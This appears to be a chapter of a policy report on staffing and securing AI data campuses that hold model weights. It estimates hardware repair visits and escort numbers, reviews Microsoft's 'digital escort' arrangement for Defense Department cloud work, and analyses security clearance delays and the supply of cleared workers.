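The usual reference point for failure rates is Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, although the GPUs it used are now two generations old. The run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Hardware caused about 78 per cent of these interruptions, with faulty GPUs and their memory accounting for 220. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of cluster reliability, gives 466 failures for the same run, but that total includes 47 planned interruptions.

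At that rate, a site with 500,000 accelerators, roughly what a gigawatt can supply at two kilowatts each, would have about 124 GPU and memory faults a day. About one accelerator in 11 would fail each year. All hardware faults together would come to about 185 a day.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operating record of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. Meta's 419 interruptions, scaled to that size, give almost exactly the same interval. The estimate may therefore be a restatement of the Llama 3 result, so it would be unwise to treat it as separate confirmation. It also includes software failures, which don't need hands-on repair.

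*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI clusters, gives a similar figure for network links alone. If each link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour. The five-year lifetime is an assumption, and measured links have failed much less often. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba found that 0.057 per cent of the links between its servers and the nearest switches failed each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce a failure about every 13 hours.

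The same paper reports that a 3,000-GPU cluster ran for 56.6 hours between failures at its most reliable. At that rate, 500,000 accelerators would have about 71 failures a day, a little over half the rate of GPU and memory faults in Meta's run. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports that memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, so newer chips are not necessarily more reliable.

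The evidence on repairs by vendors is thinner. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures requiring the vendor. The paper does not specify what the percentage counts. If it counts servers with eight accelerators each, a site with 500,000 accelerators would have between 41 and 103 failures a day. If it counts individual accelerators, the range is 329 to 822, and this eightfold uncertainty is larger than the difference between any two generations of chip.

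The failure rate also depends on the hardware's age. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced accelerators, reports frequent disruptions early in the hardware's life. A campus will therefore probably need the most repairs in its first months, when it has the fewest vetted people.

Not every fault requires a technician to visit the machine. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days because software handled the other restarts, although someone still had to replace the broken parts later. *MCCL* cites a finding that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, so a technician sent to investigate one might arrive after it had cleared. *From Detection to Recovery* warns that operators take machines out of service for reasons that include poor performance and caution, and that some of those machines have no defect.

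Other machines need several visits. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that machines with earlier failures were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and that the developers excluded them before large training runs. A secure site has a further reason to exclude such machines, since every repeat repair gives someone another chance to tamper with them. Scrapping a server after its second unexplained fault might cost less than repeatedly admitting people to look at it.

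### How many escorts a campus would need

The number of escorts follows from the number of visits and the time each one takes:

escorts employed = faults per day × hours per repair × escorts per visit ÷ productive hours per shift × cover for leave and weekends

Suppose a repair takes 1.5 hours from gate to exit, two escorts attend in keeping with the SL5 two-person rule, and each escort can watch for six hours in a shift. Machines fail seven days a week but escorts work five, so the site needs to employ 1.4 escorts for each one on duty, or about 1.6 after allowing for leave, sickness and training. With 124 faults a day, it would need about 99 escorts, equal to a fifth of the permanent staff Meta promised in Louisiana.

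On these assumptions, each daily visit requires 0.8 of an escort position. The table applies this ratio to the other failure rates, scaled to 500,000 accelerators. The last column gives the figures if software, spare machines and the site's own technicians handle three out of four faults without an outsider. The Alibaba row is calculated assuming one network link per accelerator.

| Failure rate | Faults per day | Escorts if every fault needs an escorted visit | Escorts if one in four does |
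|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GPUs and memory | 124 | 99 | 25 |
| Llama 3, all hardware | 185 | 148 | 37 |
| 3,000-GPU cluster at its most reliable | 71 | 57 | 14 |
| IBM, if the rate counts servers | 41–103 | 33–82 | 8–21 |
| IBM, if the rate counts accelerators | 329–822 | 263–658 | 66–164 |
| Alibaba, network links only | 9 | 8 | 2 |

The other inputs matter as much as the failure rate. At 124 faults a day, the site would need to employ 99 escorts. Sending one escort per visit instead of two would halve that to 50, while three-hour repairs would double it to 198. Security searches and waiting at the gate could easily cut an escort's useful time to four hours, which would raise the 99 to 149. If repairs took three hours and escorts had only four useful hours, the site would need 298.

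The formula also assumes that faults arrive evenly. On average about eight repairs would be in progress at any moment, but a bad batch of parts or a coolant leak could produce dozens of faults in one hall in an afternoon. The operator would then have to leave machines idle or let escorts watch more than one visitor. It should decide which in advance, since managers who are losing computing time will be tempted to assign more visitors to each escort.

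Cost is a weak objection to escorting. If each escort costs $200,000 a year, the figure assumed for construction observers, 99 escorts would cost about $20 million a year, or $440 per visit. Even 658 escorts would cost about $132 million a year, little more than a week's cost of capital on a $50 billion campus.

Grouping repairs reduces the number of escorts needed, but it leaves machines idle for longer, which also costs money. On a $50 billion campus with 500,000 accelerators, each accelerator represents about $100,000 of investment. If the owner writes that off over five years and pays 10 per cent for capital, a tray of four accelerators costs roughly $330 for every day it stands idle. A pair of escorts on a daily round might spend half an hour on each tray instead of an hour and a half, because they would go through the gate and check the tools only once. That saves about $290 per repair,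 while the average half-day wait costs about $165. A weekly round would leave trays idle for three and a half days on average, at a cost of about $1,150 each. Daily rounds therefore save money, but weekly rounds make sense only if the operator wants to open the hall less often for security reasons.

Given these numbers, escorting vendor technicians for routine repairs may not make sense. If every visit already occupies two trusted people with technical knowledge, those two could do the repair themselves in no more staff time than escorting takes, and the site would not need the vendor's technician. An outsider is worth admitting when the fault is unusual, or when the warranty requires the manufacturer's own staff and the operator could not negotiate an exception. If only one fault in 20 met either condition, the site would have about six escorted visits a day and need five escorts, though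 it would still need resident technicians for all other repairs.

### What an escort has to do

Most of an escort's work comes before the visitor touches anything. Resident staff move the computing job to another machine, wipe or disconnect the storage, and cut the power if the diagnosis allows it. At the entrance, the escort checks the visitor's identity against the work order, lists every tool, and compares the replacement part's serial number and seal with the shipping record. The visitor's phone and watch stay outside. The site should lend the visitor a diagnostic laptop, because an escort has no practical way to inspect the software on the visitor's own.

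Inside the hall, one escort can watch the visitor's hands while a second watches the screen and keeps the log. The log should record the times, the panels opened, the commands entered and every part that went in or came out. The escorts should take the visitor by a route that avoids other open machines. An escort, not the visitor, should seal removed drives and circuit boards in a numbered container, and both escorts should sign for it. At the end, they count the tools again.

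An escort must also be able to stop the work without asking a manager, which is hard in practice because most stops will be false alarms. At 124 visits a day, a site has about 45,000 a year. If one of those visitors is a spy and escorts wrongly interrupt one honest visit in 100, there will be about 450 false alarms and one chance to catch the spy. Technicians will complain, repairs will run late, and an escort who has never seen a spy may learn to let doubtful things pass. The operator can counter this by treating mistaken stops as part of the job and never holding them against the escort.

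Escorts may also lose attention during a long repair. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. A 90-minute repair lasts well beyond that, and much of it is routine work such as undoing screws. Two escorts could stay more alert by switching roles every 20 minutes, which is a reason to use two even if both are honest.

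A trained escort could see a visitor pocket a drive or insert an interposer (the small circuit used in the 2025 attacks on encrypted memory) between a memory module and its slot. But even an expert cannot see altered firmware or a malicious chip inside a sealed module. The site therefore needs to run a technical check after the visitor leaves and keep the repaired machine off the protected network until staff have compared its firmware with a known good copy.

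American security rules seldom specify how many visitors one escort may supervise. Thiergart and colleagues give no ratio for an SL5 site, and neither do the rules for building SCIFs. Federal rules for nuclear power plants, however, limit each escort to ten visitors in the protected area and five in the more sensitive vital areas. Those ratios may suit a group walking through a building, but a technician working on an open server needs at least one escort who is watching nobody else.

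### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented failure of escorting happened over a network. In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive data just below the classified level, including material that directly supported military operations. The department required anyone handling such data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft's engineers worked all over the world, so the company had Americans with clearances enter the engineers' commands.

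An engineer in China would take on a repair request, an American "digital escort" in the United States would pick it up, and the two would meet on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and sent the commands. The escort copied and pasted them into the government's system.

Few escorts could judge the commands. In January 2025 Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, advertised a post with pay starting at $18 an hour and rising to $28, the latter figure according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*, a summary of a later ProPublica podcast. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, while technical skills were only "highly preferred". Some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience. The company's team of about 50 handled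 hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. One member told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script with an innocent name did something harmful. He said the arrangement provided a recording and a witness, and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Insight Global disputed that its escorts were unqualified, saying it assessed their skills at interview and trained them. But the escort who spoke to ProPublica said the jobs varied too widely for anyone to learn them all.

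Microsoft wanted cheaper labour from the start. Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with the government, recalled that defence officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Crowley said the extra cost would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive. Microsoft went ahead with the escort plan even though a former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed it as too risky, and a project manager at Lockheed Martin, which hired the first escorts, doubted that the pay would attract people with the right skills.

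The company also reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox, checked code automatically and kept audit logs. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped to develop the arrangement, considered the remaining risk minimal. These measures could expose a malicious command that an escort had missed, but perhaps too late. The escort at Insight Global was sure that someone would eventually catch a harmful update, but had no idea whether that would happen before it did damage. At a site that holds model weights, detecting a theft late would do little to remedy it.

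ProPublica did not report that any engineer in China had used the arrangement to attack the government, and acknowledged that it was difficult to know. The case is strong evidence that the escorts could not supervise the work, but it does not show how often anyone exploited this weakness.

Government oversight did not catch the problem either. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted that February. The company described "escorted access" for people it had not screened but did not mention that some were foreign engineers or that the escorts could be a staffing firm's contractors. The Defense Department's IT agency accepted the plan. An outside assessor had reviewed Microsoft's security, but Microsoft had chosen and paid the assessor. A former Insight Global contractor complained to the Defense Department in 2024, but the IT agency's inspector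 general closed the case and referred it to management.

### The response to the revelations

Within days of the July article, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern and ordered two inquiries, according to the Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. An outside audit, at no cost to taxpayers, would examine the code Chinese nationals had submitted, and the department's own experts would investigate whether anyone had harmed its systems. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for public bodies.

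The department continued to allow escorts. Its officials told ProPublica in August that escorted foreign engineers might still be an acceptable risk for some infrastructure support, depending on their country of origin, if they had view-only access. According to ProPublica's summary, new rules the department issued in September allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to. Audit logs must identify the escort and the person escorted, and record the commands executed and the settings changed.

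In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress banned some people from Pentagon IT work, but sources differ on whom the ban covers. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, say it covers anyone based in China and other adversarial countries. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) also describes a ban on people physically located in certain nations. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis for contractors, instead describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even when a US citizen supervises them.

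The location reading looks more likely, because the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* refers to individuals "in covered nations". The citizenship wording closely resembles an earlier proposal by Representative Elise Stefanik, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, and GovWin IQ may have followed that text. The difference matters for physical repairs because a ban based on location would not reach a Chinese citizen who lives in Texas and works for a server maker, while a ban based on citizenship would exclude that person however good the escort. Either way, the law protects only the Defense Department's cloud, not a hall that holds a developer's own model.

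The inquiries have been slow to produce public results. The department did not comment on the status of Hegseth's two inquiries, according to the ProPublica article, which Asia Times reprinted. The act requires annual briefings to Congress, the first by June 2026. In March 2026 the department's inspector general began its *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), which covers contractors located in countries of concern, but it does not appear to have published its findings. Outsiders still cannot tell whether a decade of poorly supervised access did any harm.

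### Escorting in a computer hall

A visitor to a hall is easier to control in several ways than an engineer working remotely from China. The operator can check the visitor's identity, search their bag and call the police. The visitor can reach only the machines in front of them, while a malicious command may affect thousands of servers. The work is also less varied, so an escort who watches the same model of tray come out of its rack every day can learn what a correct repair looks like. Microsoft's escorts had to judge anything from a firewall change to a software update.

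Physical escorts have a serious disadvantage because in a hall the visitor acts first, leaving the escort a second or two to object. A digital escort could read a command before running it, ask a colleague about it or refuse. Physical work also leaves a poorer record than a log of commands, which shows exactly what an engineer did. Video of a technician leaning into a server may show mostly the technician's back. Small cameras above the workbench would help, if the recordings are stored where the visitor cannot reach them.

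Physical escorting can also fail the way Microsoft's did. Recruiters could easily check a candidate's clearance but not their technical skill, so the clearance became the qualification. The operator of an AI campus that needs 99 escorts quickly will be tempted to hire the same way, because former soldiers with clearances are easier to find than cleared people who can read a server's circuit board. At $18 an hour, 99 full-time escorts would earn about $3.7 million a year, compared with the $20 million allowed above for escorts with technical knowledge. The saving is trivial compared with the value of the weights, but a staffing contractor that wins the work on price may still try to make it.

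Keeping the vendor's specialist outside does not entirely avoid the problem. If the specialist diagnoses a fault remotely and tells a resident technician what to do, the technician is in much the same position as a digital escort. This is harmless for replacing a tray, because the technician can see and understand the whole job. But if the technician runs a diagnostic script from the specialist without being able to read it, the operator has recreated Microsoft's arrangement on its own site. The operator could require a second engineer to review every script before it runs, or accept only programs that the manufacturer has signed and the site has tested on a machine with no weights.

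Operators can measure how well their escorts perform, which Microsoft does not appear to have done. They could pay some technicians to break the rules during ordinary visits and count how often the escorts intervene. The technicians might palm a drive, plug in an unlisted device or type a command that is not in the work order. If the escorts caught all 60 of 60 attempts, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than about one in 20 violations of the same kind.

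## Whether the clearance system can supply enough people

Anyone who escorts visitors in a classified hall needs a clearance, so escorts reduce the number of people the government must clear but do not remove the need. In 2026 a contractor's employee waited about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance and six and a half months for a Secret one. The government could probably clear the permanent staff of several AI campuses without much strain, provided the operators applied early. Clearing all the builders as well would be a serious burden. An operator could not avoid it by hiring people who already hold clearances, because few of them are likely to be electricians.

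### One technician's wait

An accelerator maker needs a facility clearance and a sponsor before it can apply for a Top Secret clearance for a technician who will repair machines in a classified hall. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90 per cent of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork, and the rest within 30. If a company must limit its foreign owners' influence, the target for that step is a further 45 days on average. This could affect many suppliers, since Taiwanese companies assemble a large share of the world's AI servers. These targets exclude the time a company spends looking for a sponsor.

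Suppose the maker already has its facility clearance, and the technician accepts a written offer on 4 January 2027. The technician must then fill in a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, debts and foreign travel. Completing and correcting it can take up to 15 days, which the official statistics leave out, according to an audit summarised in Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide on a recruitment site. If this takes the full 15 days, the technician submits the form on 19 January.

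ClearanceJobs reports the average times that DCSA presented to the NISPPAC committee in September 2026. For a contractor's Top Secret case, initiation takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. At those averages, the investigation would run from 8 February to 16 May, with investigators checking records and interviewing the technician and people who know them. Adjudicators, who weigh the findings and decide, would finish on 19 September. A Secret case relies mainly on record checks and would end on 4 August.

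Mistakes add to the wait. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that 2.9 per cent of submitted cases are rejected. Missing fingerprints and incomplete forms are common reasons, and each rejection takes 12.5 days on average to correct.

If the hall holds sensitive compartmented information, the technician may still be unable to start in September, because a government agency must also nominate them for access to it. Contractors told NISPPAC in March 2026 that the military departments had left problems with these nominations unsolved for over a year. An Air Force pilot programme cut the processing time by 60 to 80 per cent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost working time, so the delay is avoidable. The hall may also still be waiting for approval. One overloaded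 accrediting organisation takes 12 to 18 months to approve a secure facility, which is longer than the average Top Secret clearance takes.

The investigation costs much less than the wait. DCSA has recently charged agencies several hundred dollars for a Secret investigation and between $5,000 and $6,500 for a Top Secret one, and the Defense Department normally pays for its contractors' employees. A company that hires a technician at $100,000 a year and waits 243 days for the clearance pays about $67,000 in wages before the technician can do classified work. It can avoid this by delaying the start date until the clearance is granted, but a skilled technician may take another job in the meantime.

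### What the published times measure

Official sources give very different times for what looks like the same clearance process. Some count only the investigation, and many leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The government also groups cases by risk. The high-risk group includes Top Secret clearances and the moderate-risk group includes Secret clearances, but both also include civilian jobs that don't involve classified information.

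| What the figure covers | Period and cases | Secret or moderate-risk | Top Secret or high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA's investigation only | April–June 2026, fastest 90 per cent | 49 days | 67 days |
| DCSA's investigation only | April–June 2026, all cases | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, government-wide | October–December 2025, fastest 90 per cent | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole process, contractors | October–December 2025, fastest 90 per cent | 156 days | 227 days |
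| Whole process, contractors | Presented September 2026, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Preliminary determination | April–June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |

*How long does it take to get a clearance* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) gives the contractor figures for late 2025. The council's targets for the whole process are 40 days for moderate-risk cases and 75 for high-risk ones, so contractors wait three to five times as long as the government intends. The council's latest available report covers April–June, as the July–September one does not appear to be out yet.

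The government-wide times have probably improved since late 2025. The Performance Accountability Council lists them as falling to 85 and 148 days in January–March 2026 and projects 82 and 146 days for the following quarter. But the January–March figures match the projections that Jones found in the previous report, so they may still be estimates.

Operators cannot hold the government to a legal deadline for clearances. A 2004 law set a 60-day goal, which Congress repealed in December 2023. Jones notes that the replacement sets no number of days.

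### Why contractors wait longer

Contractors' investigations take only slightly longer than average. In the latest figures, a contractor's Secret investigation averaged 59 days, compared with 57 for all moderate-risk cases, and a Top Secret investigation averaged 97 days, compared with 82 for all high-risk cases. The larger delay is in the adjudication that follows, which takes 117 days for a contractor's Secret case, about twice as long as the investigation.

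DCSA partly caused this by working through its backlog of investigations. Donna McLeod, then a senior policy adviser at the agency, told NISPPAC that the finished cases had flooded the adjudicators. Between the end of September 2025 and 21 February 2026, the number of Defense Department contractor cases under investigation fell from about 23,800 to 13,500. Over the same period the number awaiting a decision rose from about 5,800 to 12,100, an increase equal to more than half of that fall.

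McLeod expected adjudication to speed up by the following quarter because of a drive to close straightforward cases. The September figures show little sign of this, although they include the slowest tenth of cases, which makes them look worse than the older figures. Software could help with Secret cases in which investigators found nothing troubling. The government's eVetting service already decides simple cases automatically, and by June 2026 it had been adopted by 39 of the 68 agencies that the Performance Accountability Council wants to use it.

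### Bad data and late software

An operator planning its opening date should treat all these averages with caution. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found serious errors in the government's data on how long clearances take. According to Jones, the auditors checked 42 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024. They found 36 inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20 per cent. The sample was too small to give an error rate for the whole government, but the main calculation error affected the figures for 95 per cent of the clearances completed. It also led officials to wrongly conclude that the Defense Department had met a target for contractors.

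The agencies say they have used a corrected method since the start of fiscal year 2025, which would cover every figure in the table. But GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence still had no process for checking whether the data agencies send it are reliable.

Later figures have also changed without explanation. The government-wide time for a Secret clearance in late 2025 was 104 days in one report and 92 in the next. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January–March gave 57 days for high-risk investigations, and the next report gave 90 for the same quarter. The lower figure may describe only the last weeks of the quarter, since, according to the text, investigations had reached that speed by the end of the quarter. Jones advises asking the company's security officer how long its last five applications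 took.

The computer system that should fix many of these problems is years late. The Defense Department began the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) programme after hackers stole millions of vetting files in 2015, and planned to have it running by 2019. The department had spent $2.4 billion on it by the end of fiscal year 2024 and projected another $2.2 billion through 2031, according to *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* (Collins, 2026). Auditors found that the programme still had no reliable schedule. The council's plans for faster transfers between employers and better data on early starts depend on NBIS, so an operator should not count on either.

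DCSA is more optimistic about AI. An official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes using it to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. This could save investigators a lot of time on routine records. But the "hours" in the headline cannot describe a whole case, because investigations still averaged between 57 and 82 days in the quarter when the article appeared. Faster investigations would also do little for contractors until the adjudicators caught up.

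### The backlog falls and rises again

DCSA had about 259,000 unfinished cases at the end of September 2024. It cut them to 162,000 within a year and to about 98,000 by January 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR (Legacy Metrics)* (2026) gave a target of about 80,000 for the end of September. But the backlog then grew. At the end of June it was 121,000 cases according to the council's main report, and more than 152,000 according to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

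Neither document explains the difference. The most likely reason is that the supplement includes cases that DCSA opened to follow up alerts from continuous vetting, the automated record checks on people who already have clearances. These cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. Adding 27,000 to the main report's 121,000 gives 148,000, which leaves about 4,000 cases unexplained. The council also first reported about 117,000 cases for the end of 2025 and later changed the figure to 109,000, which fits this explanation because the reduction is close to the number of alert cases at the time. However, a footnote in the supplement says its inventory covers only initial investigations, which would exclude the alert cases, so either the footnote is out of date or the explanation is wrong.

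If the explanation is right, the full backlog grew by about 38,000 cases in three months. Nearly half of the growth came from alerts about existing workers and the rest from new applicants. The Performance Accountability Council attributes the new applications to the military and to agencies hiring seasonal staff, filling urgent posts or moving jobs to a higher risk level. It also reports a hiring surge in the armed forces and federal law enforcement. An AI campus would compete with these employers for the same investigators.

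Investigation times have continued to fall, but the council warns that the larger backlog may lengthen them in the coming quarters. The averages count only finished cases, so they usually rise some time after the backlog does. An operator that applied in late 2026 could therefore wait longer than the published averages.

A government shutdown can also interrupt the process. During the one that began in October 2025, DCSA resumed work on 3 November only for contractors supporting activities that the Defense Department had exempted, according to DCSA's *Some industry personnel and security clearances to resume* (2025). A commercial campus with one classified hall might well have had to wait.

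### Starting before the investigation ends

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers in vetting start on a preliminary determination, which lets them begin after partial checks while the full investigation continues. Officials check that the worker's form raises no concerns, check fingerprints and search the records most likely to reveal a problem. In April–June 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk cases and 11 days for moderate-risk ones.

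The 80 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Agencies collect the data by hand and count in different ways, and only about half of them responded in the previous quarter. The average time for moderate-risk cases also fluctuated, from 26 days to 8 and then to 11 in three successive quarters.

For a cleared contractor's employee, the equivalent is temporary eligibility, also called an interim clearance, which is decided separately. Nobody publishes how long the decision takes. The regulation allows temporary eligibility only for US citizens about whom the government has found nothing adverse, and normally for no more than a year. Jones notes that the government can withdraw it without an appeal. If that happens to a manager whose clearance the company needs, the company must remove the manager from that role or lose its own temporary approval.

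An interim clearance at either level also does not give access to government encryption material unless the holder has a final Secret clearance from an earlier investigation. In a classified data hall that uses government-approved encryption, a technician with only an interim clearance could replace a cooling hose but could not handle the encryption keys, so the operator would need some fully cleared people from the first day.

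Interim clearances would let a campus open months earlier, but they offer little protection against an applicant sent by a foreign intelligence service, who would easily pass the partial checks. The slower parts of the investigation, such as interviews with former colleagues, are more likely to expose such a person. The risk would be greatest in the first months, when repairs are most frequent. Until a worker's investigation is complete, the operator could reduce the risk by pairing them with someone who has been fully investigated and keeping them away from drives and management computers.

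### People who already have clearances

The quickest way to staff a hall is to hire people who already have the right clearance. Moving someone between jobs within the Defense Department takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The council publishes no figure for moves between other agencies, and an Energy Department campus might take much longer to accept a defence contractor's technician.

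LaToya Coleman of the contractor Mantech has complained that unresolved continuous vetting alerts have stopped some already cleared employees from moving to new positions (Jamison 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). Contractors have no reliable way to find out when DCSA will resolve an alert.

The number of contractor employees enrolled in continuous vetting gives a rough idea of how many people a campus could recruit. Jamison puts it at 948,000 and ClearanceJobs at 984,000. Both figures come from the same DCSA presentation, so one of them probably has two digits transposed. Either is about a quarter of everyone enrolled, which implies a total of nearly four million. Jamison also reports almost 121,000 cleared people at the Energy Department, though some may also be in the DCSA total.

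Enrolment overstates the number of people doing classified work because some people who are eligible for classified information do not currently have access to it. In official counts from the 2010s, roughly seven in ten eligible people had access. Applying that share to the lower contractor figure gives about 660,000 contractors with access. People without current access are still useful to a campus and may be easier to recruit, since they can often regain it without a new investigation.

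Nobody publishes how many cleared contractors can wire a switchboard or repair a server. Electricians make up about 0.5 per cent of American workers. If the share among cleared contractors were the same, about 4,700 of them would be electricians. The number could be much lower, because defence contractors employ many engineers, analysts and office staff. It could also be higher, because shipyards and weapons plants need electricians. Computer technicians are almost certainly more common. If 3 per cent of cleared contractors had hands-on experience of servers, cooling or electrical plant, there would be about 28,000 of them.

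Only some of them would move. Many cleared jobs are around Washington or near large military bases, while developers choose remote places with cheap land and plenty of power. If one in ten of those 28,000 were willing to relocate, the 2,800 people could fill all the permanent jobs at five campuses with 500 staff each, assuming they had the right mix of skills and nobody else was hiring.

Other employers are also hiring. In September 2026, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency alone had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Cloud companies are also planning more classified capacity for the government, and that work will need many of the same skills.

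An AI developer could outbid most of them. In pay surveys by recruitment sites, cleared workers' total compensation averaged a little under $120,000 in 2024. That average partly reflects the high share of software and engineering jobs, so it is a poor guide to what a cleared electrician earns. But if a campus paid each of its 500 permanent staff $30,000 a year above the going rate, the premium would cost $15 million a year, about the same as one day's cost of capital on an idle $50 billion campus.

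Higher pay would draw cleared people to AI campuses but would not quickly increase the total number of cleared people. In the first year or two, the campuses would mostly take technicians from shipyards, weapons programmes and intelligence agencies, which cannot easily match AI developers' pay. A government that wanted AI developers to use cleared staff would therefore have to accept staff losses elsewhere or pay for more investigations and adjudicators.

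### One campus and ten

DCSA handles enough cases to absorb a campus's permanent staff easily. The Performance Accountability Council counted 142,000 initial high-risk investigations and 399,000 moderate-risk ones for the year to March 2026. The table compares those totals with several groups of workers at ten campuses. It assumes that each campus has 500 permanent staff, 200 of whom enter the core, and 4,000 builders at the peak, a quarter of them on the core. The last row assumes enough turnover among builders that 8,000 people work on each site in total.

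| Who needs a clearance | One campus | Ten campuses | Ten campuses as a share of yearly high-risk investigations | Ten campuses as a share of yearly moderate-risk investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff in the core | 200 | 2,000 | 1.4 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| All permanent staff | 500 | 5,000 | 3.5 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Builders of the core | 1,000 | 10,000 | 7 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
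| All builders at the peak | 4,000 | 40,000 | 28 per cent | 10 per cent |
| All builders, allowing for turnover | 8,000 | 80,000 | 56 per cent | 20 per cent |

Top Secret investigations for the permanent staff of all ten campuses would amount to less than two weeks of DCSA's high-risk work. Clearing the 40,000 builders to the same level would add almost 15 weeks of work and raise the June backlog of 121,000 by a third. Secret clearances would take much less work, because investigators can do most of it from records. The work would also be spread out, because the campuses would not all need people in the same year.

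The comparison is less favourable if one agency, such as the Energy Department, has to sponsor all the campuses. Figures presented to NISPPAC show only 9,265 initial Top Secret decisions for that department's contractors in 2025. Clearing 5,000 permanent staff would increase that number by more than half in the first year. After that, the campuses would need new clearances only to replace people who left.

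Turnover would still cause continual vacancies. If 15 per cent of a campus's 500 permanent staff leave each year, the operator needs 75 replacements a year. If a Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, about 50 of them would be waiting for one at any time. Part 117 rules out keeping a reserve of cleared employees, so the operator would have to rely on interim clearances or recruit people who are already cleared.

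For builders, the main problem is that many would wait longer for a clearance than they would spend on the site. A plasterer hired for ten weeks cannot usefully wait six months for a Secret clearance. There are too few cleared tradespeople on other projects to fill the gap. If a third of the 4,000 builders at one campus were electricians, that campus would need about 1,300, more than a quarter of the estimated 4,700 cleared electricians in the country. Ten campuses reaching their peak at the same time would need almost three times as many as exist.

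Builders might also be refused clearance more often than current applicants are. The head of the Defense Department's clearance appeals office told NISPPAC that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. But people who expect a refusal seldom apply for cleared jobs, and employers avoid putting them forward. If a contractor had to submit its whole crew, more of the applicants would probably have large debts or recent drug use.

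Vendor specialists are a much smaller group, and clearing them looks practical. At the earlier estimate of about six outside visits a day for a campus with 500,000 accelerators, ten such campuses would need about 420 visits a week. A specialist who can make two visits a day, five days a week, could handle ten a week. The accelerator maker would therefore need about 42 cleared specialists, or 50 if it kept five near each campus. This assumes that resident technicians do all the routine repairs and that each campus has classified work to justify the clearances.

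## Whether vetting catches dishonest or compromised workers

Clearing an accelerator maker's 50 specialists is worthwhile only if cleared specialists are less likely than uncleared ones to steal from a data hall. Vetting probably reduces the risk from people with heavy debts or criminal records, because investigators are good at finding both. It is much less certain to reduce the risk from someone whom a foreign intelligence service chose for having neither. No public study appears to have measured how much less likely cleared workers are to steal, so the evidence is mainly about how the checks work, what they find and when they have failed.

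### What an investigation can find

An investigator can find an unpaid loan in a credit report and an arrest in a police file. Neither automatically disqualifies an applicant, since adjudicators also consider how long ago it happened and whether the applicant was honest about it. A concealed foreign contact is harder to find, and investigators can discover it only if it left some trace.

Vetting may find nothing suspicious about a well-chosen recruit. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in 1984, the year before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency as an analyst. She spied out of conviction, so there was no sudden wealth to notice, and she memorised documents instead of carrying them out. The FBI did not arrest her until 2001. Nobody can memorise model weights, so a similar recruit in a data hall would have to take greater risks. However, the investigation at hiring would be no more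 likely to expose the recruit.

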